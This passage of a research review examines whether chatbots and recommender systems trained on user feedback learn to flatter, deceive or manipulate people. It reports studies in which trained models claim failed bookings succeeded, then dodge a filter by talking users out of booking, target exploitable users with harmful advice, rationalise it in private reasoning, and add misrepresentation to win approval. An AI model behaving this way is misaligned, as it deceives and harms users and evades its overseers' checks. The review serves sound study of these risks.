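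In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline replies that the judge let through. The filter prevents some replies from earning a reward but doesn't change what users reward, so training reinforces the rewarded replies that the filter misses.

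The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so these tests gave little warning of manipulation. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy model remained harmful. The tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to inspect replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training. Other researchers have since built tests for manipulation itself.

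When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had never rewarded such reasoning. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so these passages are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. They do suggest that a developer could not rely on the model's reasoning to prevent the harmful behavior it had learned from user ratings.

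### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages at a time, commented on them and picked one. The models then trained on the winning messages, and in one version also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

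GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the results for the version that learned from comments, with the gain measured as the share of contests won against the untrained model, minus 50%:

| Task and model | Gain in points | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
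| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78.

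The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. *Moloch's Bargain* reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40%, or about 4 more pitches in 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one model or training method with an increase in harm from another, so those pairs do not describe any single system.

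Llama's social media posts became more popular even though they contained less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience with demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not rise on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The amount of deception a model learns therefore depends on what its audience rewards.

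El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Success with the simulated audience carried over to people, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, since GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Unlike the simulated audience, real buyers can also check a claim and punish a seller who made it up.

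Nobody in these contests judged a later message after being changed by an earlier one. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence that training for approval can increase deception, but not that it teaches a system to change people's preferences to win later approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

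OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined a reward based on users' ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

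This evidence comes from real users but not from a controlled experiment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, and OpenAI could not say how much each change contributed. The accounts also describe a model that pleased people, but they don't show that it had learned to change their views to get higher ratings later.

The case does show how such a model can pass a company's checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. A trial that measures users' approval cannot show that their approval is a poor guide, because it relies on the same reactions that training rewarded.

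OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users later regret. But, like YouTube's longer planning horizon, it could also reward slower ways of changing what satisfies users.

Evidence from other services is weaker. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. But those platforms offer companionship, so they may attract more vulnerable people regardless of how they train their models.

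### How easily people are moved

A system can gain by manipulating people only if they are susceptible. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested people's susceptibility in a randomised experiment with 233 participants. Each participant considered three hypothetical decisions, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as responding to criticism at work). They rated four options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option was best for the situation and the other three were harmful. The harmful products included one that looked like a scam and one with a costly subscription.

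A neutral version of GPT-4o had instructions to help the participant. A manipulative version had a hidden goal that awarded 100 points for moving the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the best option. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality traits.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
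|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful changes in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the hidden goal, but the effect is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics made little difference, so a developer would not need to supply expertise in manipulation.

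Sabour and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to manipulate, so their experiment does not show whether it learns to do so from ratings. The participants also chose between unbranded products for an imaginary buyer, so they had few settled preferences to defend. The researchers measured the change immediately and did not test whether it lasted.

Participants' opinions of the system matter more for user-feedback training. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found the version with the hidden goal helpful, so most of them would not have warned a developer that something was wrong. But 97.5% found the neutral version helpful, compared with 78.9% for the version with tactics, so training on these opinions would have favoured the neutral version. User-feedback training therefore rewards manipulation only when it leaves people pleased with the system.

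### Imitation and raters' tastes

A chatbot may flatter people because it learned to by imitation, not because it learned to shape them. Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text, then on example conversations, and then on comparisons in which someone has marked one reply as better than another. The imitation could begin in either of the first two stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage to find the source of the flattery. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or gave excessive validation in personal advice.

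In all nine combinations of model and test, sycophancy before preference training was at least 92% of its level afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that these models did not need approval ratings to become sycophantic. But developers had generated much of the example data with more advanced models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the small models may have imitated flattery that ratings had produced in those models.

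Different kinds of sycophancy also appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of five model families. Models trained only on text already moved towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and moved further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it afterwards. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often after such objections.

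Even this second behaviour did not require ratings. In one model family, it was strongest after training on example conversations, and preference training then reduced it. In another family, it grew at every training stage. Yang and colleagues found that text-only models gave way much more often, but their tests used arguments and citations as well as bare objections.

Another possibility is that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people's preferred replies in three datasets agreed with the user more than the alternatives did. The margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less so:

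| Dataset | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, which a chatbot should agree with. The large margin in Chatbot Arena is more worrying because it comes from real users, in cases where the reply should have challenged them. It fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update. But the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison can't show that people become worse judges when they rate their own conversations.

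Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a user's profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A deployed chatbot that flatters different people in different ways may therefore be responding to what it has read about them, without having learned from their ratings.

### How ratings amplify what a model already does

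Imitation and ratings can work together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a model trains on a reward learned from people's comparisons. They consider users who hold a false belief, to which the model can reply with either agreement or correction. Take the simple case in which every agreeing reply earns *a* and every correcting reply earns *c*. If the model agreed with probability *p* before training, the best policy afterwards agrees with probability

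*p*′ = *p e*^(β*a*) / ( *p e*^(β*a*) + (1 − *p*) *e*^(β*c*) ),

where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time and agreement earns one point more than correction. The rate rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If the original model never agrees, *p* is zero and remains zero.

When rewards vary from reply to reply, agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies have the higher average value of *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. With strong optimisation, a few very highly rated flattering replies can increase agreement even if correction earns more on average. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

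On this account, occasional flattering replies come from imitation, and ratings determine whether they become common. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the flattery in their models came from imitation. Imitation cannot explain why the model in Williams and colleagues' simulation encouraged gambling only in users whose favourite colour was red, because a model would not learn that pattern from ordinary text. The ratings caused that difference. But these users already rewarded encouragement when training began, so the system may have exploited their tastes without changing them.

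### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these possibilities, researchers could start with identical copies of a model trained only on human-written text, which would rule out flattery inherited from other chatbots. Each copy would talk with volunteers about low-stakes subjects over several weeks, and the copies would differ only in the feedback used for further training:

| Feedback | What a rise in flattery or manipulation would suggest |
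|---|---|
| None, only more human-written examples | Imitation is enough |
| The volunteers' ratings, shuffled at random among the replies | Further training has this effect whatever the ratings are |
| Ratings of each reply by a new person who shares the volunteer's original views | Raters' existing tastes are enough |
| The volunteers' own ratings throughout | If the rise is larger than with new raters, the system may gain by changing people |

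If new raters scored the replies, the system would not be rewarded for changes that its earlier replies had caused in the volunteer. This would approximate, with real people, the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define user tampering. But the new raters would have less at stake in the conversation, so researchers would also need to measure the volunteers' opinions before the study, at the end and some weeks later. If those opinions had not changed, a higher rating from the volunteers would have some other cause.

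A single reply can also change what someone believes before they rate it, as in the booking setting. Researchers could test for this by first telling half of the raters the relevant facts, for example that the booking had failed. If training on the informed ratings stopped the false claims of success, the original raters had rated those claims highly because they believed them. If flattery persisted, that would mean people liked it even when they knew the facts.

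Such a study could not ethically include the most dangerous conversations, such as those about addiction or violence. It would also have to be large to detect targeting. If 2% of people are exploitable, a study with 1,000 volunteers would include only about 20 of them.

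## Whether recommender systems in use change what people want

Platforms constantly test recommenders on millions of real users, which nobody has done publicly with chatbots trained on ratings. These tests usually measure clicks, viewing time and return visits, and rarely whether what people want has changed. They can still help show whether the incentive Russell described operates in practice, because companies publish some of what they train their systems to maximise.

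### What platforms optimise

Training rewards a recommender for changing its users only if an item gets credit for later clicks. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) said that most recommenders in practical use estimated only users' immediate response. YouTube was then starting to account for later responses too.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that treats the user as the state in a decision process. A neural network updates a summary of the user's interests after each video. Training credits each recommendation with its own clicks or watch time and with those of later recommendations. The system could not experiment freely on viewers, so it learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, giving more weight to choices that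 the new policy would make more often than the earlier ones did. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues ignored how later recommendations would differ under the new policy, so the system estimates later rewards roughly as if the earlier recommenders would choose the remaining videos.

The feed example shows that this can be enough to create the incentive, but whether the system learns to shift the user's taste depends on what the earlier feed showed. Suppose the logs come from a feed that chose each of the ten items by coin toss. Starting with outrage instead of cooking loses 0.3 clicks on the first item, but it brings the user closer to the new taste and, in the logs, it is followed by 0.64 more clicks on the other nine. The system therefore learns to start with outrage. If the earlier feed showed outrage only one time in ten, the later gain is 0.04 clicks, which is less than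 the 0.3 lost, so the system learns to start with cooking.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the live effects of Chen and colleagues' system at less than one percent of watch time. These figures compare successive versions of one component, so they do not measure YouTube's overall gain from looking ahead.

Ie and colleagues tested a related method on YouTube's homepage. It estimates how much engagement will follow an item if the current recommender makes all later choices, then favours the items with the highest estimates. Like YouTube's earlier predictions of session watch time, this can approach long-term planning if repeated after each update. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a method that also learns from recorded sessions, but corrects for differences between the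 old and new policies over several recommendations in a row, so its estimates reflect more of what the new policy would do next.

Pinterest chose to predict delayed outcomes without planning. For *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), the company's engineers first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in visits by people who rarely use the site. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted such a rise, but skimming many categories did not. They then added three rewards to the models that rank images:

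- The first counts the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, with less weight for more distant ones.
- The second is a penalty for images that people open and abandon within a second, or half a second for less regular users.
- The third doubles the training weight of images that people engage with although they lie outside their established interests.

Each live test on the home feed covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The first reward increased weekly active users by 0.1% and sessions with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search, by 0.36%. With the third reward, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

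Like the YouTube system, Pinterest's ranking models can come to favour images that change people, because their training data record what followed each image. This can happen even though the models never compare sequences of recommendations. The third reward comes closest to directly rewarding a change in the user. Wang and colleagues present it as a way to help people find new uses for the site, and engagement outside someone's known interests may only mean that Pinterest's record of their interests was incomplete.

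A recommender system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou does plan ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained to estimate the total value of future interactions between a user and a video's creator, from clicks to follows to paid gifts. The system uses this estimate, which assumes that it will make the best choice at every later interaction, to move the creator up or down in the user's ranking. Interactions between the same two people can be far apart, and the engineers could link only 47% of them to an adjacent one in the logs, so a second model predicts the pair's state at their next interaction. With a discount factor of 0.9, which worked best in offline tests, the tenth interaction counts 39% as much as the first.

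From July to October 2024, the company tested the system on 20% of its Kwai live-stream users, more than 20 million people. Revenue rose 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and authors gained 8.3% more new followers. On the Kuaishou short-video feed, a version that optimized for watch time increased average viewing by 0.13% and weekly retention by 0.02%.

Recommendations can affect a user's attachment to an author, which in turn affects later gifts, so this objective can give the system a control incentive over the attachment. Li and colleagues openly aim to strengthen that attachment. Their results do not show how much of the extra revenue came from creating attachments and how much from finding authors whom people were already inclined to support.

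### What experiments on people have found

Laboratory experiments show that a recommendation can alter what people say they like. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants saw a predicted rating before giving their own. In two of them, participants rated a television programme straight after watching it. An artificially high prediction raised people's ratings and a low one reduced them, roughly in proportion to the distortion. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system was unreliable. If a company trained its system on such ratings, its predictions would seem more accurate partly because they had influenced the ratings. But the experiments measured judgements made within minutes, so they do not show that anyone's taste in television changed.

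Larger experiments have changed the feed itself, mostly to study politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes in an election campaign?*). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. In another Facebook experiment, reducing content from like-minded sources also produced no measurable change in attitudes.

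Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made some opinions more conservative. For example, these users became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

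The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This complicates the null result from Facebook and Instagram. Users there had used an algorithmic feed for years, so turning the algorithm off for three months could not show what effects it had already had. The list of accounts someone follows is also part of the state that a recommender can alter, and it affects what they see later even if their tastes stay the same.

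*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US campaign. A browser extension reranked the feeds of 1,256 users of X so that they saw more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose how to change the ranking, so the result shows that ranking can influence people, but not that a platform's recommender would learn to exploit that influence through training.

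### A campaign that kept people awake

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed both the users and the recommender after a brief intervention. For a week in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, tried to discourage late-night viewing by boosting the ranking of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost was active between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the users assigned to the boost received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users.

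The boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it. Their total use was 2.18% higher at first, but the difference faded after the sixth week. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, their recommendation feeds also had a 3.9% larger share of games and a 2.4% smaller share of books than the control group's.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues split the number of videos that people played into two factors:

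videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

The recommender had shifted towards categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see. People played a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed interests the system had underestimated, after which it matched people with videos more accurately. On this account, the users' tastes did not change.

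The users may also have changed. Luo and colleagues cannot rule out that the celebrities strengthened people's general attachment to the platform, although live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not touch, stayed the same. Users may also have formed a habit of staying up late, since the effect lasted longest at night. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not change the mix of categories. But if people watch different things at night, more night-time viewing would change the mix by itself. The experiment did not include a survey of what people wanted or whether they were glad to stay up late.

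In either case, a small change in exposure affected later viewing for weeks, which is one of the conditions for Russell's argument. But the platform's staff chose the intervention and intended the opposite result, so the experiment does not show a recommender influencing people because doing so increases its reward.

### Better prediction or a changed user

A new recommender may get more clicks because it better predicts what users want, because it has changed what they want, or because it presents items in a way that draws more clicks from the same tastes. In the feed example, the platform would record the same 6.9 clicks if the user had always clicked outrage items with probability 0.69 and the system had only just learned this. Users can also click strategically, which makes these causes harder to tell apart. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*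 (2021) found that people often understand a recommender well enough to predict what it will do.

*To Recommend or Not* (2022) points to the lack of a credible comparison with a world without recommenders. The problem is worse for researchers outside the companies that run these systems. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether the company's recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences. Its measure of this difficulty, Barrier-to-Exit, rose over the period among users whose preferences did change. But the ratings are only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses, and they don't show what it recommended. The rise could also have come from changes in who rated books or which books were available.

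Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, avoid the problem of the missing comparison by using simulated users whose initial preferences they know. They measure the share of a user's clicks that goes to the items the user would have liked best at the start. If a recommender gets more clicks while this share falls, they count the gain as manipulation. For repeated recommendations, they also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the user's list of favourites has changed.

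One simulation in the study's 2022 preprint uses the decoy effect, in which people find an option more attractive beside a similar but worse one. A traveller who initially prefers a fast, expensive journey can also choose a slow, cheap one or a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Moving the cheap journey and its decoy to the top of the list raised the average click rate only from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the fast journey's share of clicks fell from 50% to 24%.

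In another simulation, users see up to 20 items, one at a time, and their interest in ten topics can change. Better items keep them on the platform longer, so a recommender can gain by moving them towards topics with better items. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner that exploits this with a recommender that follows initial interests, and trained two neural networks on an equal mix of data from both:

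| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Network without recent clicks | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| Network with recent clicks | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

Both networks learned to predict clicks and did not plan ahead, but the one that was given a user's recent clicks behaved much like the planner whose data it had learned from. In the other simulations too, recommenders generally became more manipulative when more of their training data came from a manipulative one. A company therefore cannot rule out manipulative behaviour just by replacing a planning system with a predictive one if the new system trains on the old one's logs.

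The study shows that a higher click rate need not reflect a more accurate estimate of what people originally wanted, but it is less successful at identifying users whose tastes have changed. The decoy changes the traveller's choice but not how much they value speed or money, so the first measure can indicate manipulation when tastes are constant. The second measure does detect changed tastes, but it cannot distinguish a taste for outrage from a new interest in advanced recipes.

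The study's use of real data does not remove these problems. For one simulation, Zhu and colleagues used a model of users that other researchers had fitted to logs from a games company. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks produced a preference shift of 0.77, while one that simply followed users' initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65, so most of the change occurred without any attempt to exploit changes in preferences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but the users in this experiment were simulated. To apply the method to actual people, a company would need to know their preferences before its recommender influenced them.

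### How a platform could test for the incentive

These studies give good evidence that recommendations can influence choices, and some evidence that they can influence attitudes. The objectives used at YouTube and Kuaishou could also give a recommender an incentive to change users. But no published experiment appears to show that a deployed recommender learned to change people because doing so increased its reward.

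A platform could investigate whether its recommender changes what people want by randomly dividing users among three versions. The first would be rewarded only for immediate clicks, and the second for later engagement as well. The third would also be rewarded for both, but with a path-specific objective based on each user's initial tastes, so that it got no reward for changing those tastes. Comparing the second and third would approximately test for user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. Each version would need to train only on its own users' data because, as Luo and colleagues warn, a shared system can carry what it learns from one group to another.

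All three groups would also see a few items that the platform had drawn at random from the same pool and shown in the same positions, before, during and after the trial. Since no recommender chose these items, a difference in how people respond to them would suggest a difference in taste:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The second recommender gets more engagement, but all groups respond alike to the random items | It knows people better or presents items more effectively |
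| Responses to the random items change equally under the second and third | Users change, but as a by-product |
| Responses change more under the second, towards whatever earns it more engagement | Training favours changing users because it pays |

In the first case, the platform could rearrange the same items at random to see whether the advantage came from their presentation. In the last case, it would also need to check that the third recommender was not just worse at recommending items. An early loss of clicks followed by a larger gain, as in the simulated polarisation, would be further evidence of tampering, especially if it occurred only among users whose tastes could profitably change.

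A platform could detect small effects. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21% in the chance of clicking an outrage item, at the 5% significance level, it would need to show one such item to about 26,000 people in each group. The Kuaishou test involved several hundred times as many. After the trial, the platform would also have to give everyone the same recommender and keep measuring for several months, because a passing mood can also change what people click. It could then survey people to find out whether they had noticed the change and whether they welcomed it.

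## Whether manipulation can be identified and forbidden directly

A developer might avoid the dispute about how to model people by forbidding a system to manipulate them. The same rule could cover both a feed that represents its users as click probabilities and an assistant that models their goals. But the rule would work only if someone could recognise manipulation, either during training or when checking the system's behaviour afterwards.

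### Four criteria and a chatbot that expresses hurt

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. To see how these apply, suppose someone using a companion chatbot types "good night" at eleven. The chatbot replies that it feels hurt because the user always leaves so soon, and the user stays for another half hour.

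The chatbot has an incentive to influence the user if, for example, the company rewards it for every message a user sends. A plain farewell ends the conversation, while the hurt reply keeps 30% of users for ten more messages, so it earns three extra messages on average. But the chatbot might have learned the line from novels, in which case training rewarded it for reproducing such lines, not for keeping users talking. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole training setup as well as the objective.

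A system has intent, in this sense, if its behaviour can be understood as planning how to achieve some objective, which implies nothing about a machine's mind. One possible test is the adaptation test from *Discovering Agents*. If replies that sound hurt started to make users leave sooner, further training would remove them from a chatbot rewarded for long conversations, but not from one that had merely copied them from novels. Another is whether the system predicted that the reply would serve its goal at least as well as the alternatives. Such predictions are hard to extract from a neural network, which may not represent the user's guilt separately.

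Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Here the user can see the expression of hurt but may not know that the company rewards long conversations. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. This scheme does not account for a user who recognises the hurt reply as a guilt trip, resents it and stays anyway. The user can still close the app, so this is not coercion in the sense the paper takes from the philosopher Allen Wood, which means leaving someone only one acceptable choice.

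People also differ in what manipulation they notice and accept. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed false authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery and politeness. A minority accepted or preferred replies they had recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

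Judging whether a reply harmed someone requires a baseline for how that person would have fared without it. Half an hour of conversation may deprive a student of needed sleep before an exam, but it may help someone who would otherwise have spent a bad night alone. The need for a baseline is also a difficulty for penalties on preference shifts.

The criteria can therefore disagree about the same words:

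| Origin and result of the hurt reply | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned because it prolongs conversations; the user believes it and loses sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied from novels; the user believes it and loses sleep | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Tried once at random in training that rewards long conversations; the user believes it and loses sleep | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
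| Learned because it prolongs conversations; the user sees through it but still loses sleep | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned because it prolongs conversations; the user believes it and is better off for the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Covertness is unclear in the second case because the system has no goal that the user could be unaware of. A rule that required all four criteria would catch only the first case, but a rule that required just an incentive to influence people would forbid too much. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program would be useless without its incentive to change what students believe.

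### How well judges recognise manipulation

Current tests mostly look for manipulative tactics or their effects and set aside where the behaviour came from. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or seeking emotional support. Each conversation lasted four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. The researchers gave the tested model a hidden target and a description of the user's weak points, and had it write out its private reasoning before each reply. A second copy of GPT-4o read the reasoning and the replies and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

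Of the 13 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. These four are among the most capable, but GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower. Models tended to blur definitions and agree with users' mistakes early in a conversation, then make up facts or authorities in the middle. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence, the two tactics closest to the hurt reply, appeared mainly in later turns. A test with a single question and answer would probably miss much of this behaviour.

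The scores are rough. For 1,680 of the conversations, Yue and colleagues also had people score the tactics. After adjustment for how generously each person scored, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459, so one set of scores explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The AI judge was told not to give zeros lightly and to find as many tactics as possible, which probably raised the totals.

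*CogManip* also reports that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of about −0.89. This is weak evidence about people, because the instructions gave the simulated user a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the chatbot targeted a weakness, and the same AI judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

Google DeepMind has tested the effect on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either read cards arguing for one side or talked to the model for at least five turns, and gave their opinion again. In one version, the model had a covert goal of moving them towards one side and instructions not to deceive them. In another,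 it had the same covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model that had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal. The effects differed much less. Among people who had started out on the opposite side, these shares switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured:

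| Subject | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference to switching only for supplements. In the policy conversations, a filter that removed every reply with a listed tactic might therefore have left most of the model's influence intact. Some of that influence may have come from sound arguments, so leaving it intact is not necessarily a failure. But the number of tactics and the number of changed minds are not good substitutes for each other.

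Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may use guilt mainly with people who are already resisting. Still, they suggest that the most recognisable tactics are not always the most effective.

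On clear cases, the AI judge's accuracy was 94.8% against labels by outside experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3%. Experts then reviewed a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with laypeople. The Google DeepMind team takes this as a sign that the judge captures something more stable than lay opinion. But 0.15 is still very low, so developers lack a dependable standard for training a system to avoid borderline manipulation.

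### Whether some models are simply more manipulative

If manipulativeness were a stable trait, a developer could measure it once and reject models that scored badly. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested this with six models in 13,590 scenarios. They varied whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how far it needed manipulation to succeed. They used six environments:

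| Environment | What counted against the model |
|---|---|
| Bargaining over 100 tokens | Overstating how much it valued them by more than 10% |
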